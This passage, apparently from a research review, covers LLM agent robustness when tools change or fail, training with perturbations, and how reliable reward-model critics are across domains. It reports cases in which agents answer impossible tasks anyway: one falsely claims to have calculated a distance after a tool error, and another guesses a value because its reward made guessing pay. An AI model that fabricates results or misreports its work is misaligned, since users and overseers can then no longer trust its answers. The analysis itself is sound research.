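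Reinforcement learning clearly did better than supervised training with renamed and redirected tools, but worse with altered requests. Padding a request with small talk lowered the reinforcement-trained agent's score by 30 percentage points and the supervised agent's by 7. The agent's success in the medical domain is also limited evidence that it can adapt, because each medical tool corresponds to an original tool and the steps stay the same.

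Lv and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage with tools to how each method learns. In the supervised demonstrations, tool names never change and every call works, so the model can learn to continue the demonstrated steps regardless of what the tools return. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes during training, and ignoring an error lowers its reward.

In one case, the distance tool returned an error message that `mode=3` was now required. The reinforcement-trained agent repeated the call with the new value. The supervised agent wrote that the new mode changed which of the two points was the main one, and went on to look up a phone number.

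Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have preserved an ability that supervised fine-tuning damaged. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly an agent gives up on a tool that has stopped working, with 1 for switching at once. When the error message named a replacement, the original model already averaged 0.90 before either kind of training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.99, but supervised fine-tuning cut it to 0.21. Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate 30 times smaller, which may have left more of the original model intact, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the learning rate.

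Both agents struggled when no replacement was suggested, even though a working substitute was available. This is the closest test so far of the situation in which the booking agent gets an empty list of flights. Empty results cut the reinforcement-trained agent's accuracy from 91.4% to 62.5%, and its accuracy was only a little higher with an explicit error. After a plain error, the untrained model averaged 0.57 on switching and the reinforcement-trained one 0.37, so here even reinforcement learning made the model worse at switching.

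### Reversed steps and impossible tasks

Reversing the order of the lookups cut each agent to 48% of its normal accuracy, while the original model kept 69%. A name now gave a phone number instead of coordinates, and the other lookups were also reversed. Getting a phone number from a name therefore took one call instead of two, and getting coordinates took two instead of one. The tool descriptions included these changes, but both agents often acted as though the old order still held.

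Renaming a tool leaves the plan intact, because the agent still needs the same kind of tool at the same point, but changing the order makes the plan wrong. Neither kind of training required the model to work out the order from the descriptions, since the order never varied and memorising it always worked. The near tie between the two methods may be partly luck, because the supervised agent scored between 13% and 17% at three earlier points in training and then 39.7% at the end.

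The agents also failed to recognise tasks that had become impossible. In one test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no substitute existed, so the right response was to say that the task couldn't be done. The supervised agent refused in 0.2% of these cases, compared with 12.2% for the original model. In one run, it received the error but claimed to have calculated the distance and answered 10,343.2 meters.

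The reinforcement-trained agent usually acknowledged the error. In one run it wrote that the distance tool seemed to be unavailable, proposed assuming a distance of about 10,000 meters "for the sake of this exercise", and gave that as its answer. In another run it correctly refused, but Lv and colleagues found that it, too, rarely did so.

The agent's reward helps explain this. Every training task had an answer, so a refusal could earn at most the 0.2 for correct format. A wrong guess in the right format earned the same 0.2, and a correct guess earned 1. Guessing was therefore never worse than refusing, and the agent had no reason to learn when to stop. The agent had already detected the error, so better error detection wouldn't fix this.

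Simulated tools might behave differently from real ones, so the group also replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the Chinese map company Amap. They retrained both agents and saw the same patterns.

### Training on runs that go wrong

The remedy that Lv and colleagues propose, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, adds such problems to the supervised training data. In the default version, 30% of the data consists of altered trajectories, of three types:

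- An unexpected response interrupts a successful run, and the model learns the corrective action that follows. For example, a search tool reports that it has moved, and the agent calls the new one.
- A fatal error occurs with no alternative, and the model learns to refuse.
- Tools get new names and reworded descriptions, while their functions stay the same.

The group tested the remedy on one hard change from each level. The first three columns below show the change in accuracy relative to unchanged tasks, and the last shows the share of impossible tasks that the agent refused.

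| Training data | Familiar name, new function | Redirected tool | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| All three alterations | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| Unexpected responses only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| New names only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

Each alteration mainly fixed the problem it resembled, and the model learned to refuse only from examples of refusal. Using new names also helped when the order was reversed, perhaps because the model could no longer rely on memorised names and had to use the descriptions. Altering 30% of the data worked slightly better than altering 20% or 40%.

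The size of some of these gains is uncertain. Results in the study's appendix imply that the agent given ordinary supervised training lost 52% of its accuracy when the order was reversed, rather than the reported 28%, and between 21% and 41% with redirected tools, rather than the reported 45%. The improvement in refusals is too large for such discrepancies to matter. The table doesn't show how often the retrained agent refuses tasks it could have done, but its accuracy on the other tests stayed close to normal, so it can't have refused many of the tasks in them.

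A more basic limit is that the remedy partly removes the shift between training and testing, rather than preparing the agent for unknown changes. The unexpected responses in the training data include redirected tools and outdated values, and the tests use the same kinds of change with different wording. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn to handle a type of problem its developer anticipated, but they provide less evidence about how it would handle unanticipated ones.

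Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning with the larger and newer models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. During training, simulated users give ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded instructions, and tools fail, cut off their output or return wrong information. The noise affects at most half of the attempts at each task. The noise increases only when the success rate on noisy attempts is within five percentage points of the rate on clean ones. A trained evaluator supplies the rewards, so training involves a learned critic, but the critic does not help the agents during the tests.

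The tests covered six kinds of customer service, including airline bookings and food delivery, with and without noise. Averaged over the six, the results were:

| Model and training | Clean | Noisy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.6% | 22.1% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 35.9% | 27.5% | 8.5 |
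| Qwen3-32B, trained with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 5.6 |

Training with noise closed about a third of the gap and also slightly improved results on clean tasks. These gains are much smaller than those in the sandbox, but the tasks are harder and more varied. Some of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark, which likewise divides noise into user problems and tool problems, so the agents were again tested on a familiar type of shift.

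Training with noise can make an agent more or less reliable, depending on how developers introduce the noise. On food delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B succeeded 16.0% of the time after training without noise, 21.5% after training with gradually increasing noise, and 13.3% after training with noise in every attempt.

### When conditions change during a run

In the experiments described so far, each change was in place from the start of the task. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents in long sessions where the set of working tools changed partway through. The idea comes from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

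The agent handles scheduling requests over 90 turns, with three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works at a time, and the working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Tool names and descriptions stay the same, but a call to the wrong group returns a failure. This makes the test easier than the booking agent's, where the agent gets an empty list. The agent can find the working group after at most two failed calls.

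Ye ran four models 16 times each and compared sessions in which the working group changed after turn 40 with sessions in which it didn't. Completion here means the agent called at least one working tool and any supporting tools it needed, without taking forbidden actions.

| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, new group | Focus, ordinary prompt | Focus, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
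| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The "new group" had never worked before in that session. All four models completed fewer tasks after the switch, and the three other than GPT-5.5 often stuck to a fixed routine that left out the working tools.

The focus score is calculated by taking the share of calls that go to the working group after each change and multiplying these shares together. Very different habits can produce a low score. GPT-5.5 scored low because it kept calling several groups at once, which wasted calls but usually included a group that worked. This is harmless when the calls are searches but risky when they are purchases.

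Ye then added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved greatly and no longer missed the working tools after a switch to a new group. The other two barely improved. So the stronger models could adapt but didn't by default, and the added instruction fixed most of that. Weaker models may need a different kind of help.

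*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game with hidden rules. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 squares around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Certain tiles turn into a key, a hazard or nothing, according to a rule the agent doesn't know. Conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent may jump to another square every 50. At step 100, its movement becomes less reliable and looking around uses more energy.

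Success rates over 50 games per grid size were low:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 2% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 games, each rate near 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so most of the differences among the first four models could be due to chance. The game also tests changing conditions less than its design suggests, because those models' successful games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, and many ended before the agent's own abilities changed at step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied the sources of difficulty one at a time and found that frequent jumps could even help GPT-5.2, but they ran only five games per setting, too few to support firm conclusions.

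*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a slower change, an economy that starts well and then turns bad. The agents manage a consumer lending company's finances for 132 simulated months. Each month, an agent can bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, and the run ends if the company runs out of cash.

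Only 16% of runs across eleven models lasted to the end. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, as conditions worsened. Qwen3.5-9B survived in 80% of its runs, compared with 20% for the far larger Qwen3.5-397B and none for GPT-5.4. Two experienced finance professionals also took part, and both survived. They raised a large cash reserve in the first 20 months and updated the accounts in 94% of months.

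GPT-5.4 looked around at the start, did nothing in 99% of months and let the money run out, which is a different failure from misreading a downturn. Every run included the same downturn, so there is no comparison with a stable economy, where some of these companies might also have failed. Ye's test is stronger evidence that change itself causes failures because it compares otherwise identical sessions with and without a change.

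### What the reasoning trace contributes

Most of these agents reasoned before they acted, either in writing or internally, and many still failed. They might have done worse without reasoning, so their failures don't show whether it helped. The cleanest test would run the same agent under the same changes with reasoning on and off, which the main comparisons in the experiments above don't do.

The grid game comes closest to comparing agents with and without reasoning. Qwen3-235B, run without its thinking mode, won 1 game in 150, while the reasoning models won between a fifth and a half of their games. But the models also came from different developers, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The same problem affects the Princeton finding that reasoning models are generally more reliable.

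Controlled experiments have been done on much smaller models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports on models trained from scratch in an artificial environment, where the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. They then changed the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the prompt. Chain of thought worked on problems close to the training data but broke down under even moderate shifts, sometimes producing fluent steps that contradicted each other. The paper concludes that such reasoning imitates patterns from training and is a "brittle mirage" beyond them.

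In a sceptical blog post, Goedecke points out that the model had only about 600,000 parameters. Qwen2.5-7B is more than 10,000 times larger. A model that small, trained on a single artificial task, can use little beyond what it learned from that task, while a large model has been trained on many kinds of problem, presented in many ways. The experiment therefore shows that writing out steps doesn't by itself make a model generalise, but not how far a large model's reasoning generalises.

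*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives conditions under which a model rewarded only for its final answers learns to reason step by step. In one experiment, a small model was trained to follow a chain of 12 links, using examples that needed at most four steps. It also handled examples that needed up to 11. According to the theory, this depends on having enough simple examples in the training data. The experiment changed only the length of the problem and involved no tools, so it didn't test how an agent reacts when a tool returns something unexpected.

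The agent experiments give some idea of where reasoning goes wrong. In the Beijing sandbox, one task required the agent to calculate the full price of a ticket from its discounted price of 18.8, under a new rule that the discounted price is 0.1 times the full price. The supervised agent wrote down the new rule correctly, but then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94, when the right answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2, the rate for child tickets during training, gives 94, so the agent seems to have used the old rate in its calculation.

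Reasoning can also reinforce an early mistake. In the finance simulation, Qwen3.5-397B formed an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records. It ran repeated forecasts that supported the plan, never updated the accounts, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

An agent can become more robust without reasoning more. On noisy retail tasks, the Qwen3-8B model that Chen and colleagues trained with noise succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the version trained without it. Both used almost the same number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 11,000 per run. They differed in what they did after reasoning, with the noise-trained version making fewer tool calls and writing longer messages to the user.

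A trace may still be useful to a critic when it doesn't help the agent. The reinforcement-trained agent stated in its trace that it was assuming a distance of 10,000 meters, so a critic reading the trace could have caught the assumption. A critic that saw only the final answer would have had no sign that the number was a guess. The supervised agent's trace was less helpful because the agent falsely wrote that it had done a calculation. A critic could have caught this only by comparing the claim with the error message one line earlier.

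## Offline tests of reward models on unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar reasoning

A critic that reads an agent's trace can catch an error such as an invented distance only if it judges that kind of trace and task accurately. Researchers usually test this offline. They collect problems and attempted solutions that they already know to be correct or incorrect, then check how often the critic's scores match. These tests make it easy to change one thing at a time, such as the subject of the problems or the model that wrote the attempts, but they can't show whether an agent would do better with the critic in a real run.

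### Familiar problems, unfamiliar reasoning

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, kept the subject fixed and varied the policy. Their critic was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an open 7-billion-parameter process reward model for mathematics. Four of the seven policies were ordinary mathematical models, which write a short worked solution. The other three were reasoning models, which try ideas, question them and check the results in long traces. All seven are small models from 2024 and 2025.

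At each step of a solution, the policy produced five possible continuations, the critic scored them, and the software kept the one with the highest score. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of a single attempt without the critic.

| Policy | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
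| Mathstral-7B | Ordinary | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | Ordinary | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Ordinary | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |

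The critic raised the accuracy of the ordinary models in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 15 percentage points. With the reasoning models, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, on OlympiadBench, the critic raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 24% to 41.5%. Dontsov and colleagues state that the critic consistently failed to help reasoning models, and they don't discuss this result. It may be a mistake in the table. If it is correct, the critic helped the DeepSeek model on average.

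The evidence that the critic doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. MATH500 has 500 problems, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, and most of the individual drops in accuracy could be due to chance. Even a good critic could have done almost nothing for Qwen3-8B, which solved 74% of the problems in one attempt and only 75% in at least one of four. But this critic also failed to help gpt-oss-20b, which had more room to improve, solving 72% in one attempt and 78% in at least one of four.

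DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning but did not learn to write long traces, and it gained as much as the other ordinary models. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the long traces, rather than reinforcement learning itself, explain the difference, though their evidence is a single model.

Part of the problem may be that the experiment treated all the text up to a blank line as one step. In an ordinary solution, a step is usually a calculation that is either right or wrong, but in a reasoning trace it may be a remark such as "let me verify with a smaller example". A critic that learned to label calculations has no correct score to give that remark. If the critic gives confident continuations higher scores, selecting by those scores could also remove the doubts that lead a model to correct itself, although the experiment didn't test this.

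### What the critic's internals show

Dontsov and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the critic. They first took 12,000 steps from each policy and trained linear probes, which are simple regressions on a network's internal activations, to predict the critic's score from each of its 28 layers. With ordinary solutions, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and the fit peaked in the second half of the network. With reasoning traces, the probes explained more than 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onward.

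Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the critic judges reasoning traces by superficial patterns, because a probe can predict its scores from early layers, which have done little processing. This is plausible, but the probe shows only that the early layers contain information that correlates with the score, not that the critic uses it. Suppose a critic sensibly gives low scores to unfinished remarks and high scores to completed calculations. Punctuation alone could separate the two, so a probe on early layers would predict the scores well even though the scores were reasonable.

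To find out which patterns matter, the group trained sparse autoencoders on the critic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. The autoencoders had 32,768 features per layer, with about 60 active at a time. For each feature $f$ in a middle layer, the researchers compared its average activation $\bar a_f$ on the two kinds of text:

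$$\text{Score}_f=\frac{\bar a_f^{\text{reasoning}}}{\bar a_f^{\text{reasoning}}+\bar a_f^{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

To qualify, a feature had to score above 0.7, which means at least 2.3 times as much activation on reasoning traces, in at least 80% of 72 comparisons between sets of traces. The results held in 36 further comparisons. Of the 50 features that qualified, 10 respond to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "slope" and "remainder", and 40 respond to formatting, including whitespace, special characters and punctuation.

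The 80% therefore applies to the 50 features that the researchers picked because they are more active on reasoning traces, not to the critic as a whole. Reasoning traces look different from ordinary solutions, so any list of features that tell them apart will include many that detect formatting. A critic could also have such features without their affecting its scores.

The experiment by Dontsov and colleagues is fairly good evidence that this critic stops helping when the policy reasons in a new way, but formatting is only one possible explanation. To learn more about the cause, researchers could switch off the 40 features and see whether the critic's choices improve, or reformat a reasoning trace without changing its mathematics and see whether the scores change. Dontsov and colleagues ran neither test. They also studied only one critic, and without its full training data they couldn't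 confirm that the data lacked reasoning traces.

*Reward Under Attack* reports stress tests of leading process reward models for mathematics. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, but the models often failed to detect deliberately corrupted reasoning. The larger problem with these models seems to be that their grades depend too little on logic, so correcting for style alone wouldn't fix them.

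### From mathematics to code

A critic that depends on a familiar style of reasoning might still do well on a new subject if the style stays the same. Results from programming are consistent with this. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes process reward models based on Qwen2.5, some trained on mathematical solutions and some on code. Each critic chose the program it rated best from eight written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The table shows the share of problems solved on four programming benchmarks.

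| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 81.1% | 72.2% | 14.2% | 49.0% |
| Majority vote of eight | 81.5% | 73.7% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| Critic trained on mathematics | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| Critic trained on code | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |

The mathematics critic beat a single attempt on all four benchmarks and beat the code critic on three. It also raised the LiveCodeBench result of the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from 25.8% to 30.3%. Some of the differences between critics are small. The 1.8-point gap on HumanEval+ amounts to three of its 164 problems.

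Surprisingly, the critic trained on mathematics beat the one trained on code at judging code, probably in part because the code critic was weak. Language models had written and labelled the code critic's training data, while people had labelled part of the mathematical data. The result is good evidence that a mathematics critic can be useful for code, but weaker evidence that it works as well as a critic trained on code, because a better code critic might have done much better than both.

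The shift was also limited to the subject. Critic and policy came from the same family of models, and the policies didn't write long reasoning traces. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a gradient-based measure and found that the critics tend to select responses with similar underlying reasoning patterns. That would help explain why changing the subject did less damage here than changing the style of reasoning in the previous experiment.

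### Scoring every step or only the result

Much of the confidence in process reward models comes from work on mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) included an early test of distribution shift, using 224 questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent to be in the training data. The process reward model was better at selecting correct answers from 100 attempts per question than the outcome reward model or majority voting. But the questions were new examples of familiar kinds of problem, and the paper describes the shift as modest.

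*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this advantage extends beyond mathematics. It compared four designs on the same base models. Outcome models judged the whole attempt, while process models judged every step, and each kind either returned a number at once or wrote an assessment first. On mathematics, the number-only process model beat the number-only outcome model, as is usually found. Writing an assessment first helped both kinds.

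They then used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 domains, including law and health. The two number-only models did about equally well. The process model that wrote assessments did poorly, and the outcome model that wrote assessments was the best overall, with no notable weakness in any domain. The ranking stayed the same when four other policies, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the attempts.

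Those four policies were the only real shift in the comparison, because the critics had trained on all 14 domains. In another test, each critic was trained and tested on the same single domain. The critics that output only a number became much worse, while those that wrote assessments became only slightly worse. This test measured how much training data the critics need, not whether they transfer to new domains. Lee, Lee and colleagues recommend the assessment-writing outcome model for "mixed/shifting domains", but they never tested it on a domain left out of training.

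They attribute the weakness of process models to errors that accumulate over long traces. In these experiments, the number-only process model gives an attempt the score of its weakest step. Suppose it has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects at least one step in an attempt with $T$ steps, all correct, is $1-0.98^T$, which is 18% for 10 steps, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

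A theorem in the paper makes a similar point. The intuition is simplest if an attempt's score is the product of its step scores, because its logarithm is then a sum of $T$ terms, each with its own error. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the logarithms of the critic's score and the true reward. Under the theorem's assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2\gamma)\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the size of the error at each step and $\gamma$ allows errors at different steps to cancel partly. The corresponding limit for outcome models doesn't contain $T$. But that is partly by assumption, because the theorem takes it as given that an outcome model's random error doesn't grow with the length of the attempt.

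The measurements support the theory only in part. Both process models got worse on long attempts, relative to the outcome models. Across the 14 domains, the correlation between the average length of attempts and a critic's improvement on majority voting was −0.61 for the process model that wrote assessments and −0.06 for the one that gave only numbers. With 14 domains, −0.06 can't be distinguished from zero.

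A second problem is that process models give low scores to attempts that recover from a mistake. Developers usually train them only up to the first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labelled errors, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Process models did especially badly on these, and the 7-billion-parameter versions did worse than the 1.5-billion ones. Outcome models improved with size. Their results fell sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, which shows that their scores depended on the steps as well as the answer.

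Whether the process models are wrong in these cases depends on what they are used for. A reader who wants a sound proof should reject one with a false step, but the developer of an agent usually wants it to recover from mistakes. A booking agent that searches the wrong date, notices, and then buys the right ticket has succeeded, but a score based on its weakest step would still be low because of the bad search. The value labels described earlier avoid this problem because they can rise again after a mistake.

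Some of the weakness of the assessment-writing process model also comes from its training data. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example assessments, and the researchers kept an example only if its verdicts matched the labels. For the process model, every verdict up to the first error had to match. Long attempts seldom passed this filter, so the process model had only 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the outcome model, and its examples were too short on average. The filter therefore introduced another distribution shift. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that scoring every step is always better, but it doesn't show that scoring steps must fail outside mathematics.

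### Judging an agent's tool calls

The critics described above judged written solutions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics can judge the steps of an agent that uses tools. Each of its 984 items contains the interaction so far, a description of the tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The critic has to pick the correct action, so guessing scores 50%.

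In one item, the user asks a file-handling agent to copy some files into another folder. The copy command works only within the current folder, so the right action is to change folder first. The wrong action calls the command with a full path. Both actions fit the user's request, and the second is wrong only because it breaks the tool's rules.

The group built the items from four existing benchmarks, using two methods. In offline sampling, a model followed a known correct trajectory and proposed its own action at one step. If the action differed in substance from the correct one, the pair became a candidate item. In online sampling, the model completed whole tasks by itself. For each failed run, another language model found the first wrong step and suggested a correction.

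Three language models then checked the candidate pairs. The group kept those that all three accepted, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 verified items, people agreed with the models 96% of the time. Two of the three checkers, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the 17 models tested, which may have given them an advantage.

The general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged between 73% and 75%. Open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families ranged from 43% to 63%, and larger ones usually did better. Three process reward models for mathematics scored between 51% and 53%, barely better than guessing, and one for web navigation scored 49%. So the transfer from mathematics to code didn't extend to tool calls, where the right choice often depends on a rule in the tool's description.

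Li and colleagues also trained three critics of their own from Qwen3-4B. One learned from labelled examples to name the better action. Another learned to reproduce a larger model's reasoning and then name the action. The last used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the right action after reasoning and 0 otherwise. All three trained on items from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so the other two benchmarks, GTA and ToolTalk, test unfamiliar tools. Averaging each pair gives:

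| Critic | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Supervised, answer only | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 88.4% |

The tools in the first column are familiar only to the three trained critics. Supervised training greatly improved results on familiar tools but made the critic worse than the untrained model on unfamiliar ones, by 20% in relative terms without reasoning and 14% with it. Reinforcement learning improved results on both kinds of tool, with a relative gain of 22% on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, in the Beijing sandbox, reinforcement learning preserved an agent's ability to switch tools, while supervised training damaged it.

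Reinforcement learning also gave the small critic the highest overall average, 78.6%, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But that lead comes entirely from BFCL, where the critic scored 86% and the three large general models scored between 41% and 46%. Scores below 50% on a two-way choice suggest that the models' choices differed from the labels for a systematic reason, such as a convention that a critic can learn only from BFCL examples. On unfamiliar tools, all three large models did better than the trained critic. A developer whose tools change often may be better off with a strong general model, although the small critic costs much less to run.

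More training data doesn't guarantee transfer either. The group made extra pairs for GTA and ToolTalk by inserting wrong actions into correct trajectories. Training on these pairs improved results on GTA by more than 22% in relative terms but made little difference on ToolTalk.

### Critics that reason before they score

The supervised critic for tools did somewhat better with reasoning than without it. Several other experiments compare critics that output only a score with critics that write an assessment first. This comparison matters when conditions change because a critic that writes can work through an unfamiliar case instead of mapping it directly to a score.

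In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter critics on the same 23,000 mathematical examples. One answered "yes" or "no" about each step directly. The other first reasoned about the step and ran a short program to check it. They were tested on ProcessBench, whose score combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy in finding the first error in wrong ones. The direct critic scored 60.0 and the reasoning critic 75.2. Averaging eight assessments raised the reasoning critic's score to 80.5. A critic trained to reason without programs reached 78.8 with eight assessments, so most of the gain came from reasoning.

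All the training problems came from one collection, MATH. ProcessBench also includes easier school problems and harder olympiad ones, so its averages mix familiar and unfamiliar levels of difficulty. To test a change of policy, the group had the critics choose among solutions by Google's Gemma 3 12B, whereas the training solutions came from a Qwen model. The reasoning critic still did better than the direct one.

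Lee, Bai and colleagues separate familiar and shifted results more clearly. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained several critics from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, about 43,000 prompts with ranked answers. Their own design, LatentRM, has two parts. A generator writes an assessment $z$ of the candidate answers $x$, and a scoring model reads it and returns a number for each answer. Training adjusts both parts to maximise

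$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct ranking, $p_\theta$ is the generator and $p_\varphi$ is the probability that the scoring model's numbers give to that ranking. The generator thus earns its reward for assessments that help the scoring model, even if the scores it writes itself are wrong.

The familiar test data came from the same sources as the training data. Its metric is Kendall's τ, roughly the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The two shifted benchmarks, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, use the share of pairs judged correctly. RM-Bench tests whether a critic notices small differences in content despite differences in style, and PPE Correctness uses hard questions with checkable answers.

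| Critic | Familiar data (τ) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Reasoning, no reward training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Reasoning, trained | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Combined, separate goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

On familiar data, the number-only critic ranked about 84% of pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the trained reasoning critic. On RM-Bench, the number-only critic scored almost 6 points lower than the reasoning critic. The gap was largest on the hard part of the benchmark, which tests resistance to misleading style, where the number-only critic scored 61.6% and the reasoning critic 75.9%. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have chosen the critic that did worse on RM-Bench.

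On PPE Correctness, by contrast, the trained reasoning critic scored 1.8 points below the number-only critic, with especially weak results on programming and instruction following. It also scored lower than it had before training. The untrained version beat the number-only critic on both shifted benchmarks, so some of the benefit of reasoning was already in the base model, and training on familiar rankings partly removed it. The combined critics did best on all three overall measures, though each result comes from a single training run.

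Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, found similar trade-offs with a critic that reasons in two rounds. It first selects a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems, then rereads the answers with those problems in mind. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best number-only critic, which had 70 billion parameters. The number-only critic scored higher on RewardBench (95.1% to 92.1%) but 15 points lower on RM-Bench. The critics had different base models and training data, and the benchmarks don't separate familiar from shifted cases, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

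Results peaked at two rounds of reasoning and declined with three or four, possibly because the critic began to report faults that didn't exist. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning critic took 15.9 seconds per judgement, while a 7-billion-parameter critic that gave only a number took 0.015 seconds. The longer delay may be acceptable for one final review of a booking, but less so after every step.

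Small reasoning critics often do poorly. JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64.3% in the comparison by Jiao and colleagues, below every number-only critic they listed. In figures collected by Lee, Bai and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic J1 scored 52.8% on PPE Correctness, close to guessing, while a number-only critic of the same size scored 62.5%. The smallest GenPRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 57.3 on ProcessBench, well above a number-only critic of the same size but below the best 7-billion-parameter number-only critics, which reached about 74. Size isn't the only factor, since LatentRM, with a 4-billion-parameter base, beat much larger critics.

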